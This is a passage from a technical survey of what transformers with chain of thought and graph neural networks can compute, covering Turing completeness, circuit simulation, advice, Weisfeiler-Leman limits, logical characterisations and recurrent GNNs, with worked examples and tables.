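Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine that runs in polynomial time, writing one token per machine step. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which its head moved. The chain is thus a log of changes. It never contains a copy of the tape, so the transformer has to reconstruct the cell it needs at each step:

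1. It adds up all earlier moves, +1 for right and −1 for left, to find the head's current cell.
2. It looks for the most recent step at which the head was at that cell. The symbol written then is what the cell contains now. If there was no such step, the cell still has its original content.
3. The feedforward network applies the machine's rule for this state and symbol, and the transformer writes the next token.

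The second step is the hard one because attention computes averages. At position i, the transformer represents the head's cell h only as the fraction h/i, whose denominator differs at every position. To solve this, Merrill and Sabharwal form the vector (h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i) and rescale it to length 1. Rescaling removes i, so the same cell always gives the same vector, and the dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if the cells are the same. The dot product is about 0.95 for cells 1 and 2, but for cells 1,000 and 1,001 it is less than 1 by only about 5·10^−13, so the precision has to grow, like log(n + t). A second term in the attention score favours the most recent match.

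As an example, take the problem of whether a string contains a 1. The following machine solves it in a roundabout way that forces it to read its own writing. It moves right and replaces every bit by its opposite, moves back left and checks whether all the new bits are 1, and finally writes the opposite of the result in cell 0, just left of the input. On the input 00 it does this:

| Step | Cell | Last write to this cell | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move |
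|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 0 (input) | 1 | right |
| 2 | 2 | none | 0 (input) | 1 | right |
| 3 | 3 | none | blank | blank | left |
| 4 | 2 | step 2 | 1 | 1 | left |
| 5 | 1 | step 1 | 1 | 1 | left |
| 6 | 0 | none | blank | 0 | stop |

The answer is 0, meaning "no". At steps 4 and 5, the transformer must ignore the 0s in the input and use the 1s it wrote at steps 2 and 1. Merrill and Sabharwal's machines keep the input on a separate tape, but one tape is enough here. An input of n bits takes 2n + 2 steps. The machine's rules are the same for every n, and the transformer stores them in the weights of its feedforward network.

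A transformer that writes out polynomially many intermediate steps still can't solve problems outside P, because an ordinary program can simulate it in polynomial time. With n input tokens and t intermediate steps, each of the n + t positions attends to at most n + t others, so the simulation takes about (n + t)² operations on short numbers.

With shorter chains, a transformer can solve fewer problems. With about log n steps, it can solve only problems in L, the logarithmic-memory class, so it probably can't solve connectivity for directed graphs. With about n steps, it can recognise every regular language, including the permutation task that fixed-depth transformers probably can't solve in a single pass. About n² steps are enough to solve directed graph connectivity.

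The construction assumes a transformer that uses average-hard attention, lets each position attend only to earlier positions and not to itself, and applies layer normalisation to selected parts of a vector. It doesn't need position encodings.

### A circuit in the position encodings

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, use the chain of thought to evaluate a circuit, one gate per token. For example, four gates can compute whether a two-bit input contains a 1. Nodes 1 and 2 are the input bits, node 3 is NOT node 1, node 4 is NOT node 2, node 5 is node 3 AND node 4, and node 6 is NOT node 5.

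The i-th token of the sequence is the value of node i. To write it, the transformer needs to know the gate's type and its sources, and it finds both in the position encoding of the token before. On the input 00:

| Position | Token | Instruction in the position encoding | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (input) | NOT 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | NOT 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 AND 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | NOT 5 | 0 |

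Two layers are enough. The first fetches the value a of the gate's first source, and the second fetches the value b of the other source. The feedforward network then computes

relu(1 − a − c) + relu(a + b + c − 2),

where c is 0 for a NOT gate and 1 for an AND gate. For node 5, all three numbers are 1 and the result is 0 + 1 = 1. For node 6, a is 1 and c is 0, so the result is 0 whatever b is.

The numbers have a constant number of bits. Rounding even helps, because the scores of the wrong positions are so negative that their exponentials round to 0, so softmax attention selects a single position. The width has to grow, since each encoding contains three position numbers in binary. With k bits per position number, the vectors have 3k + 6 coordinates, which is 15 for the two-bit circuit and 42 for its 1,000-bit version with 2,000 gates.

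A transformer can simulate a circuit with T gates in T intermediate steps, so polynomially many steps are enough to solve every problem in P/poly. The attention and feedforward layers work the same way for every circuit. The position encodings store the circuit as a list of instructions, and this list can be unrelated from one input length to the next, so the encodings are advice in the sense of the earlier sections.

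Li and colleagues call their class non-uniform and point out that it shrinks to exactly P if a suitably limited program has to generate the parameters from n. The two theorems then agree. Without that requirement, they differ in where the instructions are. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer has a finite set of rules in its weights and must compute anything else it needs, whereas Li and colleagues' transformer receives a new list of instructions for every n. Li and colleagues defend the non-uniform setting by noting that a model with trained position encodings already needs more parameters for every additional position.

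They also show why very short chains add little. A chain of ten bits has only 1,024 possible contents, so a circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one in which every token matches what the transformer would have written. A chain of log n bits has a number of possible contents polynomial in n, so constant-precision transformers stay within AC0 even with about log n steps.

### Experiments with and without a chain

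Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers of various depths, all with width 512, each on up to a million batches of 64 new examples. The tasks were adding numbers modulo 2 or 7, composing permutations of five objects, repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime, and evaluating a random circuit. Only modular addition is known to be easy to do in parallel.

Some models learned to give only the final answer, and others learned to write the partial results as a chain. A chain also gives a model more labels to learn from, so a third group served as a control and had to predict the same partial results at the input positions, but couldn't read them back.

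On the permutation task, models without a chain mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing one of five numbers. With a chain, even shallow models did well. A single layer was enough for repeated squaring with a chain, but every model without one found the task hard. On modular addition, shallow models in the control group handled moderate lengths, but models with a chain still did better on long inputs.

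These experiments match the non-uniform theorem more closely than the uniform one, because Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each sequence length. They don't show that one model learns a procedure for all lengths.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) repeats the comparison on problems like the permutation task, and also erases the chain after the model writes it. At every input length tested, small transformers trained from scratch were always right with their chain and fell to chance without it. Open-weight reasoning models given the same problem in words also fell back to the baseline. A chain of bounded length helped them less as the input grew, which is expected if the number of necessary steps grows with n.

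### How many steps are necessary?

A transformer can compute the parity of n bits by writing out the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, which takes n tokens. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if every attention head attends to exactly one position, any chain for parity needs at least some constant fraction of n tokens.

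The proof that short chains can't compute parity has to deal with the fact that the whole input can influence which position a head attends to. For example, a single head can compute the AND of n bits by attending to a 0 if there is one. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits so that every value inside the network depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c doesn't grow with n. Suppose this leaves 900,000 of a million bits free, and the chain has 1,000 tokens. If each token can be determined by fixing 100 more bits, then fixing 100,000 bits determines the whole chain and the answer. Flipping any one of the 800,000 bits that are still free changes the parity but not the answer, so the answer is wrong for some inputs.

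The bound applies even if each input length has its own transformer with its own width, as long as the numbers of layers and heads stay bounded. It doesn't apply to average-hard attention, which can count 1s and so can compute parity without a chain. Trained transformers seem to behave more like the hard-attention model. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity for up to 500 bits and kept only every k-th partial result in the chain. The models succeeded up to about k = 3. Chains of meaningless dots, even ones much longer than the input, helped much less than partial results.

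Multiplication and finding a median also need linearly many steps under hard attention. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reports a lower bound of about |E|·log|V| steps for reachability in a directed graph without cycles, with edges E and vertices V. It also notes that researchers have found few lower bounds of this kind.

### "Transformers are Turing complete"

A model of computation is Turing complete if it can compute everything a Turing machine can. Whether transformers are Turing complete depends on their precision, their position encodings and the number of intermediate steps they can write. All the results showing that they are Turing complete allow any number of steps, since a Turing machine may run for any length of time.

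The first proof, in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019), also simulates one machine step per token. It needs arbitrary precision, mainly for the position encodings. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, the version published in 2021 uses encodings that contain i, 1/i and 1/i². Pérez and his co-authors note that the result fails at fixed precision. The encodings can then take only finitely many values, so they only enlarge the alphabet.

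Another early proof of Turing completeness uses recurrent networks. Bhattamishra and colleagues showed in 2020 that a transformer can simulate a recurrent network, then cited Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem that recurrent networks are Turing complete, as *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brosamle and Eckstein, 2026) recounts. In this construction, the precision can grow in proportion to the machine's memory, not just to the logarithm of that memory.

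Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, keep the precision and the number of parameters constant. Their transformer simulates a *Post machine*, which has a queue instead of a tape. At every step, the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back. A context window of s tokens works the same way, since each new token pushes out the oldest. The transformer has one layer with one attention head, which attends to the oldest token in the window. The encoding marks this token with a 2, the newest with a 1 and all others with a 0.

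The position of the 2 changes with the window length, so one part of the network still depends on the input length. Li and Wang state this and give the formula. The formula is about as simple as a rule for building the network can be, provided that a program can compute the window length s(n). If s(n) could be any function, we could choose it to be even when the n-th program halts and odd when it doesn't, and the transformer could then determine whether that program halts by going once around the queue.

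With this encoding, constant-size transformers with a window of about s(n) tokens solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about s(n) tape cells. The chain may be far longer than the window, since simulating t steps of a machine that uses s cells takes up to about t·s tokens.

By contrast, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a transformer cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length if nothing in it depends on the input length n. Their model uses softmax attention and encodes positions as rotation angles, a common choice in language models. At fixed precision, the angles eventually repeat and small attention weights round to 0. Such a transformer cannot even compute every sum of the form 1 + 1 + … + 1, because each additional term changes the answer.

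With unlimited precision, they show that changing one token before the last changes the output vector by at most

C·(ln n)^(L−1)/n

for a transformer with L layers, where C doesn't depend on n. For two layers, this limit falls by a factor of 500 as n goes from a thousand to a million. The transformer's preference for the correct next token therefore can't stay above a fixed margin if a single digit can change the answer. It remains open whether such a transformer could be Turing complete with an ever smaller margin. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, do prove completeness for softmax transformers with a chain, but for arbitrary languages they have to add a relative position encoding.

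| Source | Precision | What else changes with n | Tokens for t machine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | about log(n + t) bits | nothing | t |
| Li and Wang | constant | one mark in the position encoding | up to about t·s |
| Li and colleagues | constant | width and all position encodings | one per gate, for circuits |
| Qiao and colleagues | constant | nothing | impossible for some machines |

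Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses the same weights for every n, and only its precision grows. Qiao and colleagues read most earlier theorems, including this one, as providing a different transformer for each maximum length, which is too strong in this case. The negative results don't refute the construction, since it uses average-hard attention.

External memory can also extend what a transformer can compute. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, argue that whether a transformer is Turing-complete depends on how the system manages its context. Qiao and colleagues prove that fixed-precision transformers can simulate any Turing machine if simple tools read from and write to a memory for them. They also compared using an external memory with answering in a single response on 1,300 arithmetic expressions.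 At 30 operators, three language models were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate when they did one operation at a time with the memory. On short expressions, the memory sometimes made no difference or reduced accuracy, because each extra call is another chance for an error.

### The prompt as a program or as advice

The results so far use a different transformer for each Turing machine. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single transformer is enough if the prompt may contain a program. For every computable function, there is a finite prompt that makes this transformer compute the function on inputs of any length.

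They write the prompts in a small language for a machine with two tapes of bits. The instructions move a head, write a bit, jump to another instruction if the current bit is 0 or 1, or stop. A 0 in the input becomes 10 on the tape and a 1 becomes 11, which leaves 00 to mark blank space. The search for a 1 in a string then takes six instructions:

1. If the bit is 0, the input has ended, so jump to "no".
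2. Move right.
3. If the bit is 1, jump to "yes".
4. Move right.
5. If the bit is 0, jump to instruction 1.
6. If the bit is 1, jump to instruction 1.

A few more instructions output the answer. The chain of thought records the program's execution and takes about t·log t tokens for a function that a Turing machine computes in t steps. The precision again grows like log(n + t).

The prompt in this theorem may depend on the function but not on the input or its length. It is an ordinary program, so the transformer still can't solve the unary halting problem. Qiu and colleagues observe that a finite prompt can't list the answers for infinitely many inputs.

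If the prompt may change with the input length n, it serves as advice, as in the advice transformers of the last section. Those answer in a single pass and reach only non-uniform TC0. With a chain of thought, one fixed transformer can solve any problem in P/poly, given a suitable prompt of polynomial length for each n. The prompt describes a circuit for inputs of that length. For two-bit inputs, it could be "3 = NOT 1, 4 = NOT 2, 5 = 3 AND 4, 6 = NOT 5". Evaluating a circuit from its description takes polynomial time, so by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem the transformer can do it for every circuit, with a chain of polynomial length. It can't solve problems outside P/poly, because a polynomial-time program that receives the same prompts as advice can simulate it.

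Li and colleagues put the same information in the position encodings, which requires new parameters for each length. Putting it in the prompt requires none, so counting parameters would not reveal it. Anyone who claims that one model solves a problem at every size has to specify who writes the prompt and what they know. Someone who has seen the particular input can put the answer in the prompt, which even advice doesn't allow. But if a polynomial-time program can write the prompt from n alone, the prompts add nothing to P, as with any advice that is easy to compute.

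## What can a graph neural network compute if it may grow, and if it may not?

A single graph neural network with rational weights, ReLU units and a fixed number of layers can answer only questions in uniform TC0, and it cannot answer some very simple ones, such as whether a vertex has an odd number of neighbours. A family of networks whose size grows polynomially with the size of the graph can answer that question, along with some that no program can answer. A fixed network that may repeat its layers as many times as the graph requires can do everything a program could do by passing anonymous messages between neighbours.

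### Three steps per round

Every vertex v has a vector h_v, its state. Rosenbluth divides a layer, or round, into three steps:

1. Message: for each neighbour w of v, the network computes msg(h_v, h_w). Often this is simply h_w.
2. Aggregate: it merges the messages into one vector a_v, usually their sum, mean or maximum, so their order doesn't matter.
3. Combine: a small feedforward network computes the new state comb(h_v, a_v).

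All vertices do this at the same time. At the end, a classification function turns each state into yes or no.

As an example, take four vertices a, b, c and d with edges ab, bc, bd and cd, where a and b are red and c and d are blue. The *query*, a yes-or-no question about each vertex, is whether the vertex has a neighbour with at least two blue neighbours. A state consists of three numbers: "blue", which is 1 for blue vertices and 0 for red ones, and p and q, which start at 0. Let clip(z) = relu(z) − relu(z − 1), which cuts z to the range from 0 to 1, and let Σ stand for the sum over the neighbours. The update is

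blue' = blue,  p' = clip(Σ blue − 1),  q' = clip(Σ p).

| Vertex | Colour | Neighbours | p after round 1 | q after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | red | b | 0 | 1 |
| b | red | a, c, d | 1 | 0 |
| c | blue | b, d | 0 | 1 |
| d | blue | b, c | 0 | 1 |

After one round, p marks the vertices with at least two blue neighbours, and after two rounds, q holds the answer. The same few weights work on every graph because clip outputs 1 whether a vertex has 2 blue neighbours or 2,000.

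### Colour refinement, and a theorem about pairs of graphs

In the example, c and d have the same state after every round. *Colour refinement*, also known as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test or 1-WL, predicts such coincidences. Every vertex starts with its initial colour. In each round, two vertices of the same colour get different colours if they have different numbers of neighbours of some colour. The procedure stops when a round splits no colour. In the example, it separates a from b at once but never separates c from d.

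Colour refinement can also test whether two graphs are the same up to renaming their vertices, by comparing how often each colour occurs. Grohe notes in *Logic and the Power of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks* that the test works on almost all graphs but fails on some very simple ones. For instance, it can't separate a hexagon from two triangles, because every vertex in both graphs has two neighbours of the same colour as itself.

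In 2019 Morris and colleagues, and independently Xu and colleagues, proved that a GNN can distinguish two graphs if and only if colour refinement (1-WL) can. The summary "GNNs are as powerful as 1-WL" omits a difference between the two directions. If colour refinement gives two vertices the same colour, every GNN gives them the same state, whatever its size, so this limit applies both to fixed networks and to families of networks that grow with the input. Conversely, for each pair of graphs that colour refinement distinguishes, the theorem gives a GNN that distinguishes them, but that GNN may depend on the pair.

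The network has to depend on the graphs because aggregation loses information. For example, neighbours with values 1 and 3 have the same sum as neighbours with values 2 and 2. Hauke and Wałęga, in *How Aggregation Functions Affect the Uniform Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, illustrate a code that avoids this loss. If no vertex has more than nine neighbours, a vertex with colour k can send 10^k. Neighbours with colours 1, 2, 2, 2, 4 and 4 then add up to 20,310, and the digits show how many neighbours have each colour. Vertices with more neighbours need a larger base, and a ReLU network needs more units to turn more colours into powers. *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* reports that the networks of Xu and colleagues may be exponentially large in the size of the graphs they distinguish, while those of Morris and colleagues are polynomial.

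For graphs of one size, such a network can also work as a lookup table. According to Rosenbluth, the theorem and a result by Chen and colleagues together show that network families of unlimited size can express everything that message passing allows. A single network can express far less.

### Queries that one network answers on every graph

The logic C2 is first-order logic with only two variables, x and y, and with counting quantifiers such as ∃≥N y, "there are at least N vertices y such that". Its guarded fragment *GC2*, which many papers call graded modal logic, can only talk about neighbours. If E(x, y) means that an edge joins x and y, the formulas of GC2 are:

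- colours, such as Blue(x);
- ¬φ(x) and φ(x) ∧ ψ(x), for "not" and "and";
- ∃≥N y (E(x, y) ∧ φ(y)), "x has at least N neighbours that satisfy φ".

The example query is ∃≥1 y (E(x, y) ∧ ∃≥2 x (E(y, x) ∧ Blue(x))), where the inner part uses the variable x again.

Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020), in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, proved two statements about GNNs with a fixed number of layers:

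- For every GC2 query there is a single GNN that answers it correctly at every vertex of every graph.
- If a GNN expresses a query, and first-order logic can define that query, then the query is in GC2.

The proof of the first statement generalises the example. The state has one coordinate for each subformula, and the network computes "not" as clip(1 − h), "and" as clip(h_1 + h_2 − 1), and "at least N neighbours" as clip(Σ h − N + 1). The number of rounds depends only on how deeply the formula nests, so it is the same for every graph. The second statement holds for any aggregation and combination functions, so the limit comes from the architecture.

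The theorem would be false without its condition about first-order logic. One layer with clip(Σ blue − Σ red) determines whether a vertex has more blue than red neighbours, but no GC2 formula does. For example, a formula whose largest number is 5 can't distinguish the centre of a star with six blue and five red leaves from the centre of one with five blue and six red. Full first-order logic can't define this query either, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem. Some later papers leave the condition out. *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Set-Based Aggregation* (Bonet, 2026), for example, describes first-order logic with counting as "characterizing exactly what such networks compute", which is too strong.

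The match with GC2 becomes exact, with no condition about first-order logic, if the networks can count only up to a fixed limit. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga studied such *bounded* GNNs, whose aggregation treats any number of identical messages above some constant c as c. *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks* (Luo and Virtema, 2026) extends the correspondence to networks that collect messages over small patterns instead of single edges. With a triangle as the pattern, one fixed network can detect whether a vertex lies in a triangle, which colour refinement rules out for ordinary GNNs.

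### Questions about the whole graph

GC2 cannot express "x is red and there is a green vertex somewhere". A GNN with L layers can't either, as Barceló and colleagues show with a chain of L + 2 red vertices. Turning the last vertex green changes the correct answer at the first vertex, but information travels only L edges. If the network may grow, n layers are enough for information to reach every vertex of a connected graph with n vertices, but no number of layers is enough if the only green vertex is in a separate component from x.

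The usual remedy is a *global readout*, which adds the sum of all states in the graph as an extra input to every combination step. For example, a network with a readout can determine whether a vertex is red and some vertex that is not its neighbour has at least two blue neighbours. The network first marks every vertex with at least two blue neighbours. It then compares the number of marked vertices in the whole graph with the number among the vertex's own neighbours, and answers yes at a red vertex if the first number is larger. Barceló and colleagues prove that each C2 query can be expressed by a single GNN with readout.

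They also trained networks on the query "x is red and there is a blue vertex", using 5,000 graphs of 50 to 100 vertices. Answering "no" for every vertex would have been right about 80% of the time. On line-shaped graphs, seven layers without readout reached only 89% even on the training data, whereas a single layer with readout was always right, including on larger graphs. On random graphs, where distances are short, seven layers without readout reached 97%. More complicated queries were harder to learn. On a query with two nested counts, the best network with readout got 90% of vertices right on graphs of the training size and 84% on larger ones, although the theorem guarantees that a single network can be right on graphs of every size.

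Barceló and colleagues left open whether their second statement has a counterpart for networks with readout, that is, whether every first-order query such networks express is in C2. Luo and Virtema credit Hauke and Wałęga with proving in 2026 that some are not, and Grohe cites Funk and Kojelis for the corresponding result on properties of whole graphs. Hauke and Wałęga's proof needs combination functions more complicated than one linear step followed by an activation.

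### An upper bound for a fixed network

GC2 is only a lower bound on what a GNN without readout computes. To study how much more such a GNN can compute by counting, Grohe uses a stronger logic, *GFO+C*, the guarded fragment of first-order logic with counting. Like GC2, it quantifies over vertices only through edges, but it treats numbers as objects. The term #y (E(x, y) ∧ Blue(y)) is the number of blue neighbours of x, and formulas can add, multiply and compare such terms. For example, "more blue than red neighbours" compares two terms, and "an odd number of neighbours" means that some number z satisfies #y E(x, y) = 2z + 1.

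*The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* proves that GFO+C can define every query that a single GNN with rational weights and piecewise linear activations, such as ReLU, computes. These queries therefore lie in uniform TC0. Most of the work in the proof goes into expressing the network's arithmetic in the logic, including sums over any number of neighbours. Together with the result of Barceló and colleagues, this gives

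GC2 ⊂ queries of a single GNN ⊂ GFO+C,

and both inclusions are strict. "More blue than red" separates the first two classes.

The property "has an odd number of neighbours" separates the last two, as a star with d identical leaves shows. If the network sums messages, every number it computes at a given vertex is a polynomial in d for large enough d. This is because summing over the leaves multiplies a polynomial by d, weights and biases form linear combinations, and a ReLU either leaves a polynomial unchanged or replaces it with 0 once d is large. To recognise odd d, the output would have to stay above 2/3 for odd d and below 1/3 for even d. It would then cross 1/2 infinitely often, which no polynomial does. If the network takes the mean or maximum instead, the centre gets no information about d, because all the leaves send the same message.

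### Networks that grow with the graph

A family has no trouble with this query. In a graph with n vertices, a vertex has some number d of neighbours between 0 and n − 1, and summing a 1 from each of them gives d. For any k, the expression

relu(d − k + 1) − 2·relu(d − k) + relu(d − k − 1)

is 1 if d = k and 0 for every other whole number d. The network for size n adds up these spikes for all odd k below n. It has one layer and about 1.5n hidden units.

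For any set S of whole numbers, not just the odd numbers, a family of the same design can determine whether a vertex's number of neighbours is in S. If S is the set of numbers of programs that halt, the family solves an undecidable problem, as the single threshold gates did for strings of ones.

In logic, *built-in relations* serve the same purpose. A formula can use these arbitrary relations on the whole numbers, which do not depend on the input graph. If S is such a relation, the formula S(#y E(x, y)) defines the query. On graphs with n vertices, this formula depends only on the entries of S from 0 to n − 1, which amount to n bits of advice. In general, the numbers in a formula stay below some polynomial in n, so built-in relations amount to advice of polynomial length.

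*The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* proves that GNN families of polynomial weight and bounded depth compute exactly the queries that GFO+C with built-in relations can define. Bounded depth means that neither the number of rounds nor the depth of the feedforward networks inside them grows with n. The *weight* of a GNN is its number of units plus the sum of the absolute values of its parameters. In the odd-number family, biases make up most of the weight, which totals about 760,000 for n = 1,000.

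A parameter such as 0.4220684424… adds less than 1 to the network's weight, however much information its digits contain. Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network used such digits to store a whole family of circuits, but it runs for more steps on longer inputs. The measure works here because the depth is bounded. Each layer can magnify a rounding error by at most a polynomial factor, and a fixed number of polynomial factors is still polynomial, so about log n bits of each parameter determine the answer. Grohe's proof uses the same limit on error growth to replace arbitrary real parameters and smooth activations with rational parameters and piecewise linear activations.

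It follows that all these queries lie in non-uniform TC0, but they don't make up the whole class, because small threshold circuits can also find triangles. A circuit receives the vertices in a numbered order, while the vertices of a GNN are anonymous. Random features remove this limitation by giving every vertex a random starting number. These numbers almost certainly all differ, so they put the vertices in order. Even with 30-bit numbers, the chance that at least two of 1,000 vertices share a number is about 0.05%. With distinct numbers, a vertex can detect a triangle by recognising its own number when it comes back after three steps.

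With random features and global readout, graph neural network families of polynomial weight and bounded depth compute exactly the queries in non-uniform TC0, if they only have to be right with probability at least 3/4. Grohe removes the randomness in the proof with Adleman's argument, which replaces the random bits with advice. Nobody has determined the exact class of queries that such families compute with random features but without global readout.

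A single network can receive as much advice as any family of networks if its functions may be arbitrary. Hauke and Wałęga show that GNNs with a fixed number of layers and arbitrary aggregation functions express exactly the queries of an infinitary version of GC2, in which a formula may join infinitely many others with "and" or "or" as long as the depth of nested quantifiers stays finite. For example, "the number of neighbours is in S" is such a query for every set S, whether or not S is computable. The network does not change with n, but its aggregation function is an infinite table, like the position encodings that listed the halting programs.

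### What repetition restores

A *recurrent graph neural network* applies the same layers again and again, for a number of rounds that depends on the graph. It can decide whether a vertex has an odd number of neighbours by storing the number d as c and repeating

c' = relu(c) − 2·relu(c − 1) + 2·relu(c − 2),

which subtracts 2 if c is at least 2 and leaves 0 and 1 as they are. Five neighbours give 5, 3, 1, and the answer is yes. With 1,000 neighbours this takes 500 rounds but no new weights.

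Rosenbluth and Grohe (2026), in *Repetition Makes Perfect*, prove that a graph neural network that repeats a single layer can compute every computable function that message passing permits. The layer uses sum aggregation, ReLU units and rational weights. Each vertex starts with its own features, the number of vertices n and the length of the longest feature in the graph. One coordinate of its state holds the result, and another becomes 1 when the vertex has finished. If a computable function gives the same value to any two vertices that colour refinement cannot separate in graphs of equal size, then one such network computes it on graphs of all sizes.

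The proof has three phases:

1. The network simulates colour refinement. So that sums don't mix up the messages, it handles one colour at a time and counts how many neighbours have it. A colour that records its whole history would become exponentially long, so each vertex stores a compact version, of about n³·log n bits for features of moderate length.
2. From its colour, each vertex computes a graph that colour refinement cannot distinguish from the input. A theorem by Martin Otto from 1997 shows how to do this in polynomial time.
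3. Each vertex runs the desired algorithm on its reconstructed graph. This takes no further messages, and Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem provides a recurrent network for any algorithm.

In the second phase, a vertex of a hexagon may reconstruct two triangles instead. The output is still correct, because the function has the same value on both graphs. If an algorithm needs T(n) steps, the network needs on the order of T(n) rounds plus a polynomial in n, so a polynomial-time algorithm takes polynomially many rounds.

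The network needs n as an input. Without it, a vertex in a triangle and a vertex in a hexagon always pass through identical states, so the network cannot determine the size of its graph. With global readout, the network can count the vertices itself. Grohe reports that a recurrent network with both global readout and random features can compute every computable function of graphs, including those that depend on triangles.

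Three queries show how the models differ. The single networks in the table have rational weights and ReLU units, and the families have polynomial weight and bounded depth.

| Model | Odd number of neighbours? | Number of neighbours codes a halting program? | In a triangle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, fixed number of layers | no | no | no |
| One recurrent network | yes | no | no |
| One recurrent network, random features and readout | yes | no | yes |
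| Family | yes | yes | no |
| Family, random features and readout | yes | yes | yes |

### When to stop, and with how many digits

Rosenbluth and Grohe's networks signal when they have finished, and their states may grow to any length. Changing either assumption changes what the networks can compute, and most of the recent work on recurrent GNNs is about such variants. The simplest query that needs recurrence is reachability, for example whether a path leads from a given vertex to a blue one. *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks and Their Connections to Bisimulation and Logic* points out that no fixed number of rounds is enough for this query, but a recurrent network can spread a mark from the blue vertices until nothing changes.

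In one earlier model, a vertex satisfies the query if its answer eventually settles on yes, but an observer can't always tell whether a yes is final. *Halting Recurrent GNNs and the Graded μ-Calculus* (2025) therefore adds a halting signal and translates every formula of the graded μ-calculus into a network that halts. This logic extends GC2 with fixed points, such as "the smallest set that contains the blue vertices and all neighbours of its members".

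Bonet asks what networks can express without a halting signal or counting. His networks aggregate with the maximum or minimum and run until their states converge. Under conditions on convergence, some of which he can verify from the weights, they express exactly the Boolean combinations of two kinds of query: whether a path leads to a certain kind of vertex, and whether all paths avoid one. They can't nest the two kinds. For example, they can't determine whether some path in a directed graph leads to a vertex from which an endless path through blue vertices starts. A network would first have to delete the blue vertices from which no such endless path starts, and then spread a mark from the rest. If it starts to spread the mark too early, some marks are wrong, and without a halting signal or a counter it can't detect when the deletions are complete.

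*Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats*, by Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, gives the main results on the number of digits. If each network uses floating-point numbers of a fixed length, recurrent GNNs have the same expressive power as a rule-based modal logic with counting. With real numbers and arbitrary functions, they have the same expressive power as a logic with infinitely long formulas. Both kinds of network express the same queries among those definable in monadic second-order logic, which quantifies over sets of vertices as well as single vertices and can express reachability.

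In *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks and Arithmetic Circuits*, Barlag, Holzapfel and colleagues (2026) work with real numbers and don't use logic. They prove that recurrent GNNs are equivalent to circuits that add and multiply real numbers and have memory gates to carry values from one pass to the next. Their GNNs may process messages with constant-depth circuits, which can contain any real constants and can differ for each number of inputs. The definition doesn't require a rule for building these circuits, so the networks can contain advice even though their layers repeat.

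Rosenbluth and Grohe's theorem holds without such advice, but it requires states whose length grows with the graph, even for yes-or-no questions. If the algorithm runs in polynomial time, polynomially many bits are enough. Grohe leaves open what recurrent networks can compute with only about log n bits, the precision usually assumed in results on transformers.

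## Which design choices matter only when the network is fixed?

When one graph neural network must serve all graphs, what it can compute depends on each of its activation, its aggregation, its messages and its way of sharing information across the whole graph. These choices make little or no difference if the network may grow with the graph. The amount of growth needed to make up for a wrong choice varies widely. A network of tanh units needs almost none to match a network of ReLUs, but for some tasks probably no polynomial amount is enough.

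### Sum, mean or maximum

When networks may grow, summing the messages is at least as expressive as any other aggregation, because the digits of a sum can encode the whole collection of messages. *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum* (2023), by Rosenbluth, Jan Tönshoff and Martin Grohe, examines whether this still holds when the network is fixed. Rosenbluth's thesis shows that the answer depends on the vertices' initial numbers.

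If these numbers all lie between 0 and 1, then for any network that uses the mean or the maximum, and any ε > 0, one fixed sum network still gives the same outputs to within ε on all graphs. For example, suppose it approximates a maximum with ε = 1/4, and three neighbours have the values 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6. Each neighbour sends four numbers that show how much of each quarter of the range from 0 to 1 its value fills. The value 0.3 becomes (0.25, 0.05, 0, 0), and 0.6 becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.1, 0). The messages add up to (0.75, 0.55, 0.2, 0). The receiver caps every entry at 0.25 and adds the results, which gives 0.7 instead of 0.6. The error never exceeds 1/4, however many neighbours there are, because an entry is positive only if some neighbour's value reaches that quarter.

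For the mean, the network avoids division by comparing the sum of the values with s times the number of neighbours, for values of s spaced ε apart. Both constructions use about 1/ε units for each number they aggregate. Errors multiply from layer to layer, so copying a deep network can require a network whose size is exponential in the number of layers. None of this depends on the size of the graph. Rosenbluth leaves open whether a smaller construction exists.

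The reverse fails even if all vertices start with the same number, since a network that only takes means or maxima cannot count neighbours. Means and maxima can't replace each other either. Suppose a vertex has k neighbours with value 0 and one with value b, which is 0 or 1. The maximum is b for every k, but the mean is b/(k + 1), so a network of means gives almost the same output for b = 0 and b = 1 once k is large. A network of maxima can't compute b/(k + 1), because its output is the same whether one neighbour has value 0 or a thousand do.

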